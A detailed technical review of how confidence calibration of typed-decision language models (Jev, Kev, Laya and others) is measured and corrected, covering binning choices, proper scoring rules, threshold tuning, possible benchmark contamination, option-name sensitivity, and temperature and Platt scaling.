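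The labels also affect the score. Emotion's labels come from hashtags, and Deußer and colleagues describe them as noisy. Gemma is usually well behind Jev in accuracy, by 20 to 30 percentage points on some datasets, but on Emotion all three models score between 56.9% and 58.5%. This similarity suggests that the labels limit all three models' accuracy. Wrong labels also raise the calibration error, as mistakes in the medical answer keys could.

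### Yes-or-no questions

Jev's probabilities for single Nouls were slightly too low. Over eight datasets, the average probability of yes was 0.465, while yes was correct for 51.8% of the questions. The probabilities were too high when a request contained one Noul for each of many labels, as in GoEmotions, where a request asks about 28 emotions in the same comment. Over all such datasets, the average probability of yes was 0.209, but yes was correct only 4.1% of the time. With 28 labels, these averages would mean predicting nearly six emotions when only about one is present. Deußer and colleagues attribute this to Jev answering each question separately, without taking into account that the labels compete.

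They scored Nouls by the probability of yes and Choices by the confidence in the selected answer. The same error can look like overconfidence by the first method and underconfidence by the second. Suppose a rare label gets a probability of 0.21 and applies 4% of the time. The probability of yes is too high. But the selected answer is "no", with confidence 0.79, and it is right 96% of the time, so the confidence is too low. A program that escalates answers with confidence below 0.9 would escalate these unnecessarily. An evaluation that reports "overconfidence" on yes-or-no questions should therefore state which probability it means.

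### How the estimate can mislead

The choice of bins can hide errors. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early language models with equal-width bins and found much of the confidence close to 0 or 1. One of the models, T5, gave almost all its probability to respiration when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, although the answer is photosynthesis.

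When confidence bunches like this, most equal-width bins are nearly empty and the top bin holds most of the answers. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1. It might contain 500 answers with confidence 0.94, of which 99% are right, and 500 with confidence 0.99, of which 94% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.965, so the calibration error is zero, even though the more confident answers are wrong six times as often. The alternative is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrow where answers are crowded. Two such bins would separate the groups in the example and give an error of 0.05. Their drawback is that a sparse part of the scale may end up in one very wide bin.

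More bins reduce the cancellation inside each bin, but they leave fewer answers in each, and small bins raise the estimated error. Even with perfect calibration, ten answers at 0.8 confidence will often include seven or nine right ones instead of eight. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so a shortfall in one bin cannot offset a surplus in another. For a perfectly calibrated yes-or-no model with answers spread evenly over 15 bins, the expected estimate is roughly 0.11 with 116 examples, the size of a set of prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text), and 0.004 with 109,800, the size of Belebele. Jev's calibration error on the prompt injections was 0.236, too high to be chance alone, but with so few examples its difference from Qwen's 0.248 is too small to interpret.

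For Choice questions, the usual calculation also ignores every option except the selected one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 support tickets the same probabilities: 0.6 for billing, 0.3 for the technical team and 0.1 for accounts. If 600 belong to billing and the other 400 to accounts, the calibration error is zero because billing is right 60% of the time, even though the probabilities for the other two teams are badly wrong. This would matter if the help desk sent a copy of each doubtful ticket to the second most likely team.

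Ordinary test sets also record only one correct answer per question, not that answer's true probability. A model could give 0.8 to two equally common kinds of question whose true probabilities are 0.6 and 1.0, and its calibration error would still be zero. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, avoided this by writing questions whose true probability follows from the text. His 365 examples come from 92 problems, which range from stated probabilities and simple counts to repeated applications of Bayes' rule. He asked each question ten times and compared the average answer with the true value.

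The average gap was 0.236 when Porcedda asked Jev for a Choice between true and false, 0.114 for a ten-level Score and 0.082 for a Noul. On the Choice questions, Jev tended to give "true" a very high probability whenever the true value was above one half. In the table, Choice questions were better calibrated than Nouls, but the tasks are very different. Most questions in the 37 datasets have a settled answer, while Porcedda asks about events that remain uncertain even to a perfect reader. His harder problems also need arithmetic. A low calibration error on exam questions therefore does not mean that a Choice probability can be used as the chance of an uncertain event.

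Porcedda suggests that Jev's Choice answers leave out a third state, "uncertain", and divide its probability between true and false. A formula based on this idea halves the average gap, to 0.120. The formula describes the answers but doesn't prove how Jev works inside. He fitted it to the same collection of problems, so it needs testing on others.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Calibration error is a poor target on its own, as model A in the opening example shows. Proper scoring rules are designed to remove any incentive to report something other than the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an event has probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

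$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The first part does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. The expected absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, however, is not always smallest when $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, it is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so that measure would reward exaggeration.

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is another proper rule, equal to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Log loss and the Brier score differ most on confident errors. On a yes-or-no question, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05 raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98, but it raises the log loss from 3.0 to 4.6. A probability of zero for the correct answer makes the log loss infinite, so evaluators replace zeros with a very small number, and the result can depend on the number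 they choose.

The opening example split the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination and a fixed part. Their usual names are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Using the notation for calibration error, with $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ as the overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_m-\overline{\mathrm{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

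The equation is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Despite the name, a lower value for reliability is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group of answers lies from the overall accuracy. These are the values for the three imaginary models, with log loss added:

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
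| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 0 | 0.054 | 0.160 | 0.106 | 0.311 |
| C | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.634 |

B and C each have a resolution of (0.6 × 0.19²) + (0.4 × 0.285²) = 0.054, because their two groups of answers are 99% and 51.5% accurate. Almost all of C's reliability penalty comes from the 400 answers with confidence 0.95, which contribute 0.4 × 0.435² = 0.076. The models rank in the same order under log loss as under the Brier score.

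The decomposition also helps explain real results. Deußer and colleagues also had the models play Blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, so there is no label noise. Jev chose the best move in 90.0% of its decisions and Qwen in 84.9%. Qwen had the lower calibration error, 0.037 compared with 0.101, but Jev had the better Brier score, 0.093 compared with 0.110. (The published Brier scores are twice as high because they add the squared differences for both moves.) The uncertainty term is 0.090 for Jev and 0.128 for Qwen. Subtracting it from the Brier score leaves +0.003 for Jev and −0.018 for Qwen, so Jev's advantage came entirely from choosing better moves.

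Jev would have had a slightly better Brier score if it had given every decision a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence did help separate right decisions from wrong ones. Of its 3,167 decisions at 0.9 or above, 99.9% were right, compared with 72.7% of the 1,926 below 0.6. But if Jev had been well calibrated, less than 60% of the decisions below 0.6 would have been right. This underconfidence worsened the Brier score about as much as the separation improved it, and an owner with labelled games could correct it.

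### Good rankings and poor decisions

A program that acts on a Noul often treats 0.5 as the boundary between yes and no. If the probabilities are skewed, this boundary can produce wrong answers even when the ranking is good. On the prompt-injection set, Jev's AUROC was 0.982, so an attack almost always received a higher probability than a harmless text. But 30 of the 60 attacks still received probabilities below 0.5, so Jev missed them at that boundary, though it raised no false alarms.

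The multi-label datasets have the opposite problem, with too many answers above 0.5. Deußer and colleagues chose a new boundary for each question, using 1,000 labelled training or validation examples, and applied it unchanged to the test questions. They measured the effect with $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

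$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Micro-$F_1$ counts the decisions for all labels together, and macro-$F_1$ averages the separate scores for each label.

| Dataset and measure | Jev at 0.5 | Jev tuned | Qwen at 0.5 | Qwen tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFAIR-ToS, unfair contract terms, micro-$F_1$ | 0.499 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.757 |
| GoEmotions, 28 emotions, macro-$F_1$ | 0.243 | 0.353 | 0.255 | 0.323 |
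| ToxicChat, attempts to evade a chatbot's rules, $F_1$ | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AGB-DE, void clauses in German contracts, $F_1$ | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.179 |

On UNFAIR-ToS, Jev's average AUROC over the eight types of term was 0.994, and tuning the boundary recovered much of what the fixed one had lost. It also cut Qwen's advantage from 8.3 points to 0.9, so the comparison at 0.5 had mainly shown which model's probabilities suited that boundary. On GoEmotions, the median tuned boundary was 0.86, well above 0.5, as expected when the probabilities of yes are too high. Tuning does not always help. On ToxicChat, the boundary chosen for Qwen did slightly worse on the test questions than 0.5.

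On AGB-DE, tuning the boundary didn't change Jev's results because 0.5 was already the best boundary on the training examples. Only 4.9% of the clauses are void, and Jev's AUROC was 0.784, which means it ranked many valid clauses above void ones. A different boundary would trade missed void clauses for false alarms without separating the two groups any better.

AGB-DE also shows that calibration error can be misleading for rare events. Qwen's error was 0.070 and Jev's was 0.264, yet Qwen found no void clauses with a boundary of 0.5.

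### Possible training exposure on MMLU

Scores from public datasets apply to new questions only if the model has not seen the answers in training. Deußer and colleagues were suspicious of Jev's results on MMLU, a long-established set of English exam questions, because Jev did better on the calculation-heavy subjects (94.3% right) than on the rest (91.3%). It got 96.0% of the college mathematics questions right without writing out any steps, although TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses.

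Qwen scored 74.7% on these MMLU subjects and 83.0% on the others, and Gemma scored 54.6% and 69.8%, which suggests that these subjects were not simply easy. On C-Eval, all three models did worse on calculation than on other subjects. Jev got only 59.6% of the high-school mathematics questions there right. A general weakness in Chinese could lower all of Jev's C-Eval results, but it would not explain why Jev did worse on calculation than on other subjects in C-Eval and better in MMLU.

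Deußer and colleagues then ran two checks on the 2,207 calculation-heavy questions. First, they moved every option to a different letter. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, but would have fallen if it had memorised the letters. Second, they removed the question and left only the subject and the options. Jev's accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had not learned to recognise the right answer from the options alone.

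Neither check can detect a model that has memorised questions together with their answers, because such a model would still choose the right answer when its letter changed and would fail when the question was removed. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation, but they cannot confirm it without access to the training data. Changing the numbers in the questions would be the decisive test, which they leave to others.

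Jev's ability has limits on other mathematics questions. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorted its problems by difficulty, and the accuracy of the later version, Jev 1.14, fell from 100% on easy problems to 63% on hard ones and 30% on very hard ones. These results don't settle the matter, because a model could still solve most MMLU questions legitimately if they resemble the easier problems.

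Exposure would also affect the calibration results. Jev's calibration error on MMLU was 0.025. If it had memorized the answers, its confidence and accuracy would both be high on those questions, but on an unpublished exam it might be just as confident and get fewer answers right. Shuffling the options cannot reveal this, so a company needs to check calibration on its own material that has never been public.

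### Jev 1.14 on images

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) extends the measurements to images and to Jev 1.14. It compares three decision models with two general models that accept images, using 45 datasets with 192,975 questions about photographs, documents, charts and diagrams. Jev 1.14's average calibration error over 42 of the datasets was 0.045. Version 1.13's average on text was higher, at 0.074, but the inputs and datasets were also different, so the gap is not evidence that the newer version is better calibrated.

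The score again depended heavily on which questions were used. Jev 1.14's average error was 0.026 on one group of 25 Choice datasets and 0.074 on a harder group of ten. The error also varied with the type of question. On the test questions that included the 25 datasets, it was 0.070 for Nouls and 0.081 for Scores.

Which model did best on those 25 datasets also depended on the measure. Jev had the lowest calibration error and the lowest Brier score, 0.159 compared with 0.163 for the open model d3-27B. But d3-27B had a clearly lower log loss, 0.364 compared with 0.476, and the two were almost level on AURC. A few very confident errors could explain Jev's higher log loss, because *OmniDecisionBench* counts a returned probability of zero as one in a trillion, so a zero for the correct answer gives a log loss of 27.6 on that question. Temperature scaling, which adjusted Jev's probabilities to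 reduce log loss, lowered it to 0.445 but raised the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.063.

The most useful addition is an experiment that changed only how the questions were presented. When the options appeared as an image instead of text, Jev's accuracy and average confidence both fell by about six percentage points, so the overall gap between them barely changed. But the error rate among the most confident half of its answers rose from 3.2% to 8.8%. Those answers are the most likely to pass without review, and a customer who monitored only the average gap would have missed the increase.

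## Eight decision models on the same requests: making a comparison fair

The developers of this-that-model-1.0, a small open decision model, report an accuracy of 94.1% for their model and 76.5% for Jev on a third party's questions. When Rafe and Das sent both models identical requests, Jev scored higher, by 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.0 on another. The two comparisons differed in their prompts and scoring code as well as their questions. Rafe and Das held these constant and then varied some conditions one at a time to see how much each could change a ranking.

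Rafe and Das tested eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of six decision models. Jev 1.13 is the only one that runs solely on its vendor's servers. The open ones are Kev-9B, Kev-0.8B, two versions of Laya, decider-2b, this-that-model-1.0 and Nimble-9B. They sent the same requests to four general models that normally write text: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-24B. They also scored conventional classifiers, most of them trained on examples of the task, on the same questions.

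The questions came from several benchmarks. Typed-decisions has 2,000 questions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and the activity logs of AI agents. In CLINC-150, the model sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories. Rafe and Das used 600 of these requests, plus 200 that fit no category. In four social-science tasks, the model decides whether an online conversation will end in a personal attack, whether a participant holds a position of power, which emotion a post expresses and how polite a request is. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, and Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries in 77 categories, served as checks.

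The table gives accuracy. An asterisk means that the model is known to have learned from training examples of that benchmark.

| Model | Typed-decisions | CLINC-150 | Emotion | GoEmotions | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.732 | 0.913 | 0.504 | 0.604 | 0.821 |
| Kev-9B | 0.712 | 0.850 | 0.528 | 0.608 | 0.849* |
| Nimble-9B | 0.685 | 0.860 | 0.514 | 0.596 | 0.843 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.597 | 0.863* | 0.805* | 0.612 | 0.828 |
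| decider-2b | 0.588 | 0.860* | 0.803* | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.451 | 0.685 | 0.516 | 0.555 | 0.830* |
| Laya (English) | 0.366 | refused | 0.504 | 0.524 | 0.010 |
| Gemma-4-31B, by likelihood | 0.742 | 0.940 | 0.474 | 0.571 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, by likelihood | 0.733 | 0.912 | 0.464 | 0.585 | 0.800 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.793* | 0.953* | 0.938* | 0.756* | 0.950* |
| DeBERTa-v3, no task training | 0.411 | 0.507 | 0.651 | 0.490 | 0.683 |

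Jev was the most accurate decision model on typed-decisions and CLINC-150, but its lead of 1.9 percentage points over Kev-9B on typed-decisions could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.0). Whether a decision model is more accurate than a general model depends on the general model. Gemma-4-31B matched Jev on typed-decisions and beat it by 2.7 points on CLINC-150, while Mistral-Small-24B trailed Jev by 7.6 points on typed-decisions and 13.2 on CLINC-150.

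Decision training can improve the model it starts from. Kev-9B scored 14.9 points higher on typed-decisions and 12.2 points higher on CLINC-150 than Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the general model its developer adapted. On the personal-attack and power questions, none of the fine-tuned decision models differed significantly from its starting model. Few models did much better than guessing on these two tasks.

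### Labelled examples and training exposure

On some tasks, a user with labelled examples has a better option than any of the decision models. After fine-tuning on each benchmark's training examples, DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with fewer than half a billion parameters, beat Jev by 4.0 points on CLINC-150 and by 12.8 on Banking77. Even a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, reached 0.948 on CLINC-150. On the power questions, however, the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.586 and Jev 0.608, a difference that could be chance.

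Conventional classifiers are much weaker without labeled examples to train on. A smaller DeBERTa that only judges whether each option's description follows from the text scored 0.507 on CLINC-150. Decision models look like a large advance when compared only with this kind of classifier, and unnecessary when compared only with fine-tuned ones. Both comparisons are accurate, but they apply to different users. A company whose categories change every week can't keep retraining a classifier, while a decision model needs only a new list of options.

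A decision model may also have learned the task during training without its user knowing. On the emotion task, decider-2b scored 0.803 and Jev scored 0.504, a gap that would normally be large enough to decide which model to buy. But decider-2b's training data included the training portion of the same collection, and the model had learned how that collection uses hashtags to assign labels. It had not simply memorised the answers, because it scored just as well on the 468 test posts whose text was absent from the training portion.

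Little of this lead carried over to GoEmotions. Rafe and Das kept 492 of its comments on which several human raters agreed, and asked the same question with the same six emotions. Decider-2b scored 0.618 and Jev 0.604, which is not a significant difference. This-that-model-1.0, which its developers adapted from decider-2b, also lost its lead.

Training on a dataset does not guarantee a lead on it, however. Both of these models were also trained on CLINC-150, yet they trailed Jev there by about five points. Kev-9B was trained on Banking77, and its 2.8-point lead over Jev was not significant. The asterisks are also incomplete, because neither TypeSafe nor Laya's developers have released their training data. Jev's suspicious results on MMLU calculation questions suggest that a model without an asterisk may also have seen the answers.

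### Stated probabilities and option likelihoods

Rafe and Das obtained probabilities from three of the four general models in two ways. For stated probabilities, the model wrote a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a probability for each option. For option likelihoods, the researchers supplied the start of that reply and computed how likely the model was to continue with each option's identifier.

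For Qwen3.6-27B, this choice changed the accuracy on CLINC-150 from 0.683 to 0.912. In 160 of its 600 written replies, Qwen gave the option's identifier followed by its description, but the parser, the code that extracts the answer, accepted only the identifier. Rafe and Das scored each unreadable reply as if the model had spread its probability evenly over all the options. When they accepted the longer form, accuracy rose to 0.907, so the format of the replies explains nearly the whole gap. Mistral-Small-24B used the same longer form in 382 of 498 replies on the emotion task, and a more lenient parser raised its accuracy from 0.243 to 0.464.

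Counting unreadable replies as errors is defensible, since a program can't act on them. But a developer could fix the parser in minutes, so the lower score is weak evidence about the model. The rule also makes calibration look better than it is. An even spread over 150 options gives a confidence of 0.007, and the resulting answer is almost always wrong, so confidence and accuracy nearly match on these replies. This may partly explain why Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on CLINC-150 was lower with stated probabilities (0.023) than with likelihoods (0.044).

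Rafe and Das credit Xiong and colleagues (2024) with finding that stated confidence tends to be too high, and Tian and colleagues (2023) with finding that token probabilities can be even worse after training on human preferences. The new results show no general winner.

| Model | Readout | Accuracy, CLINC-150 | ECE, typed-decisions | ECE, social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | stated | 0.683 | 0.126 | 0.293 |
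| Qwen3.6-27B | likelihood | 0.912 | 0.061 | 0.312 |
| Gemma-4-31B | stated | 0.942 | 0.106 | 0.258 |
| Gemma-4-31B | likelihood | 0.940 | 0.244 | 0.409 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | stated | 0.757 | 0.151 | 0.203 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | likelihood | 0.782 | 0.112 | 0.292 |

On the social-science tasks, all three models were better calibrated with stated probabilities than with likelihoods, as Tian's finding would suggest. On typed-decisions, likelihoods were better calibrated for Qwen and Mistral but much worse for Gemma. Gemma's likelihoods gave the selected option a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of those decisions, although only 74.2% of its answers were right. Its stated probabilities and likelihoods led to the same choice almost every time, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

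### Option names and definitions

Rafe and Das replaced the names of Choice options, such as "billing", with neutral ones (o1, o2 and so on) and left the descriptions unchanged. Some models rely on the name much more than others, so descriptive names would have mixed the ability to understand the description with the ability to guess from the name.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* that the names of the answers can strongly affect a model's decision. They took 1,200 yes-or-no questions that came with a written definition of each answer, such as "A human should inspect this run" for "yes" and "No human attention is warranted" for "no". Then they swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant no human attention was needed. A model that follows the definitions should also swap its "yes" or "no", so that its decision stays the same. Jev's decision changed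 on 32.5% of the questions, and Laya's on 76.9%.

Exchanging definitions could itself confuse a model, so Sun and colleagues repeated the test with options named 0 and 1. Jev then changed 2.1% of its decisions and Laya 6.5%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" had about as little effect as the digits. For Jev, the change was only slightly larger than the variation between identical runs. The everyday meaning of "yes" and "no" must therefore have caused most of the changes in the original test. In that test, Laya's AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so its probabilities ranked most cases the wrong way round. Changing the decision threshold cannot fix that, and checking the format of the answers would not reveal it, because every answer was still on the list.

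Rafe and Das ran a similar test on more models. The table shows the percentage of answers to the yes-or-no questions in typed-decisions that differed from those given when the options were named yes and no.

| Model | Yes and no exchanged | Digits | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 50.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Laya (English) | 91.3 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Kev-0.8B | 14.3 | 6.2 | 20.2 |
| Kev-9B | 6.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

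Nimble-9B, decider-2b and this-that-model-1.0 were about as stable as Kev-9B when yes and no swapped places. Gemma-4-31B changed 17.2 answers per 100, and Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B changed between 40 and 49. Jev changed even more on the social-science questions, with 97.2 answers per 100 on personal attacks and 84.0 on power.

Part of the cause is how software turns a request into text for the model. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, compared Laya, which puts each option's name before its definition, with Von, an open model whose software passes on only the definition. Changing the names had no effect on Von. Removing the names from Laya's input made it equally insensitive to them. Adding names that contradicted the definitions to Von's input reduced its accuracy from 0.851 to 0.228. Each test changed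 one line of code and left the model itself unchanged.

Including names in the input does not always cause the problem, though. According to Rafe and Das, the software for Kev and decider-2b also puts each name in front of its description, yet Kev-9B and decider-2b changed few answers. Training seems to have taught Kev-9B to largely ignore the names, because it changed 34 fewer answers per 100 on typed-decisions than the model it started from. Nobody outside TypeSafe can run the same experiment on Jev, because its software is not public.

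The problem stays hidden in most requests because the names agree with their definitions. It matters when a definition contains a rule that the name doesn't convey, for example that "escalate" applies only to customers on a certain plan. Azizi and colleagues built a test of such cases, and replacing meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. They recommend a check that needs no labelled data, which is to ask the same question twice with different names and the same definitions. If the probabilities differ, the names are influencing the answer.

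Neutral names lowered Jev's score on typed-decisions only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.732. But they are not fair to every model. When Sun and colleagues gave Laya 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. A developer who intends to keep descriptive names should test with those names, because a ranking based on neutral ones may not apply.

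The same request can't always be sent to every model in the same form. This-that-model-1.0 has no separate field for an option's description, so Rafe and Das joined the name and description with a colon. When they sent the description alone, the model's accuracy on CLINC-150 rose from 0.863 to 0.932, slightly above Jev's 0.913, but its accuracy on typed-decisions fell by 1.1 points. They kept the joined form in their main results because they had chosen it before seeing any scores, which is sound practice, but Jev's five-point lead on CLINC-150 in those results depends on that format.

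### From 5 to 150 options

To test longer lists, Rafe and Das asked about the same 600 requests from CLINC-150 with 5, 20, 50 and 150 options, always including the correct one.

| Model | 5 options | 20 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| Kev-9B | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.850 |
| decider-2b | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.938 | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.685 |
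| Laya (English) | 0.932 | 0.852 | 0.020 | refused |
| Gemma-4-31B, by likelihood | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.940 |

A test with five options would have shown decider-2b and Jev as nearly perfect and equally accurate, but with 150 options they are five points apart. The choice of wrong options made little difference for Jev, since two other random selections changed its accuracy by at most 0.013 at any list length.

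Laya collapsed because its English version reserves 192 tokens for the options, and 50 options with descriptions need 302. Its software therefore cut every option down to its neutral name, which gave Laya no information for choosing between them, and it picked from the first fifth of the list 84% of the time. Whether this should count as inaccuracy is debatable. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), which compares Jev with 23 open configurations, records inputs that exceed a model's limit as unsupported and compares models only on items that all of them can take. That is fairer to a model with a small input limit, but a customer with 50 categories still needs to know that the model can't handle them.

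A format problem can also look like an effect of list length. With written replies, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 0.863 with 20 options to 0.415 with 50, then rose to 0.683 with 150. Unreadable replies probably caused the drop at 50, since adding 100 wrong answers doesn't make a question easier, and the same model scored 0.952 with 50 options when its answers were chosen by likelihood.

Longer lists also change the meaning of a probability. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) examined the ratio of the probability Jev gives the correct option to the probability it gives the strongest rival. If Jev scored each option independently, adding another would lower both probabilities but leave their ratio unchanged. Instead, every added option changed the ratio by more than it varied between repeated runs, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. Asking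 a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but lowered accuracy by about nine points. A developer who adds a category to a help desk's list should therefore recheck the threshold.

### Temperature scaling

Before a model returns probabilities, it computes a score $z_i$ for each option $i$. Temperature scaling, the most common method of recalibration, divides all the scores by one number $T$ before converting them:

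$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and so lowers confidence, while one below 1 raises it. An evaluator tries many values on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. The evaluator can do this without the model's scores. Rafe and Das prove that raising each returned probability to the power $T/T'$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 converts the probabilities from temperature $T$ to $T'$. For example, going from 1 to 2 means taking square roots and rescaling, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

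Some developers build a temperature into the model. Kev-9B comes with a temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. This temperature reduced the ECE from 0.295 to 0.138 on the social-science tasks, which have two to six options, but raised it from 0.051 to 0.377 on CLINC-150, which has 150. The error rate on CLINC-150 was 15%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the 0.377, and the rest must be underconfidence.

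Suppose a model gives its selected option a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the rest. With two options, the formula lowers the 0.9 to 0.72 at a temperature of 2.30. With 150 options, it lowers the 0.9 to 0.13, because it raises each of the 149 other options from about 0.0007, and together they take most of the probability. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the answer in the first case and escalate it in the second, although the model's original probability was 0.9 in both.

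Rafe and Das also fitted new temperatures for each benchmark, using examples they left out of the scoring. The table shows the ECE before and after. They calculated it with ten bins containing equal numbers of answers, so the values aren't strictly comparable with those of Deußer and colleagues.

| Model | Typed-decisions | CLINC-150 | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.033 → 0.032 | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.251 → 0.038 |
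| Kev-9B | 0.087 → 0.047 | 0.377 → 0.046 | 0.138 → 0.029 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.069 → 0.037 | 0.285 → 0.031 |
| decider-2b | 0.094 → 0.036 | 0.035 → 0.025 | 0.232 → 0.032 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.196 → 0.040 | 0.055 → 0.023 | 0.331 → 0.038 |
| Laya (English) | 0.156 → 0.068 | refused | 0.158 → 0.029 |

As released, the models differ widely, and Jev has a clear advantage on typed-decisions. After fitting, most of the differences are small, and Nimble-9B has a lower error than Jev on typed-decisions. Jev's better calibration is worth paying for if the customer has no labelled examples, but worth much less otherwise.

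Pooling partly explains the low errors in the last column. On the separate social-science tasks, the decision models' errors after scaling ranged from 0.031 to 0.105. A single task can also mix overconfident and underconfident answers. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, point out that one temperature can then make calibration worse for part of the data, because it shifts confidence in the same direction for every answer. They train a second model to reject the cases a simple correction can't fit. This improves calibration but can reduce accuracy, because the rejected cases may include answers that are right far more often than their confidence suggests.

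Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. On questions with two options, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same too. With more options, the order can shift slightly because the effect on each answer depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but scaling adds no information about which answers are wrong. After scaling, Laya's multilingual version had an ECE of only 0.044 on typed-decisions, where it got 65% of the answers wrong. Its ECE was low because its probabilities were nearly even. As with model A in the opening example, its confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but didn't help identify the errors. Jev's results on the social-science tasks have the same weakness, and almost none of its answers there could be accepted at 5% risk.

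### How many local labels recalibration needs

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested recalibration on hospital records using MedJev, an open decision model they had adapted to medicine with hospital notes. In one task, the model estimated each patient's probability of dying in hospital from the records available 24 hours after admission. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.926, although this may be partly because the notes and the records came from the same hospital. But its average estimate was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died, and its calibration error was 0.286.

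A temperature can't correct this kind of error, because it moves every probability either towards 0.5 or away from it. A temperature of 0.22 would lower an estimate of 0.312 to about 0.03, but it would raise an estimate of 0.6 to 0.86. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling instead, which adds an offset $b$:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(a\,\ell+b)\bigr)},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-2.83$, an estimate of 0.312 becomes 0.026 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.08. All the estimates fall, and the patients stay in the same order of risk.

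With 50 labelled admissions, the error for deaths fell from 0.286 to about 0.03, but a model that gave every patient a zero risk of death would have a slightly lower error, 0.026. Deaths are so rare that 50 randomly chosen admissions would include only about one, which is very little data for fitting two numbers. For rare outcomes, the number of positive cases in the sample matters more than the total number of labels. With 200 labels, the error ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks. The paper's abstract gives 0.007 for deaths and mentions 50 to 200 examples, but its detailed results suggest that reaching 0.007 took more than 200.

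Those labels could also be used to train a conventional classifier. A classifier trained on about 200 labels matched MedJev's AUROC at predicting from triage data whether an emergency patient would be admitted. No classifier trained on up to 1,000 labels matched MedJev's AUROC at predicting deaths. If the existing model already ranks cases well, it is better to use a small set of labels to recalibrate it than to train a new classifier.

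The labels need to come from the task itself. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and applied it to the diagnostic cases of DiagnosisArena. It raised the error there from 0.071 to 0.112.

### Labels that come from another model

A language model with roughly four billion parameters wrote the reference answers for typed-decisions, which limits the results no matter how carefully the prompts are written. This "teacher" answered each question three times, and the dataset's label comes from the average of its answers. A model therefore scores a point when it agrees with the teacher, even if both are wrong, and loses one when it corrects the teacher's mistake. Gemma-4-31B and Jev are probably more capable than the teacher, so some of their answers that were marked wrong may be right.

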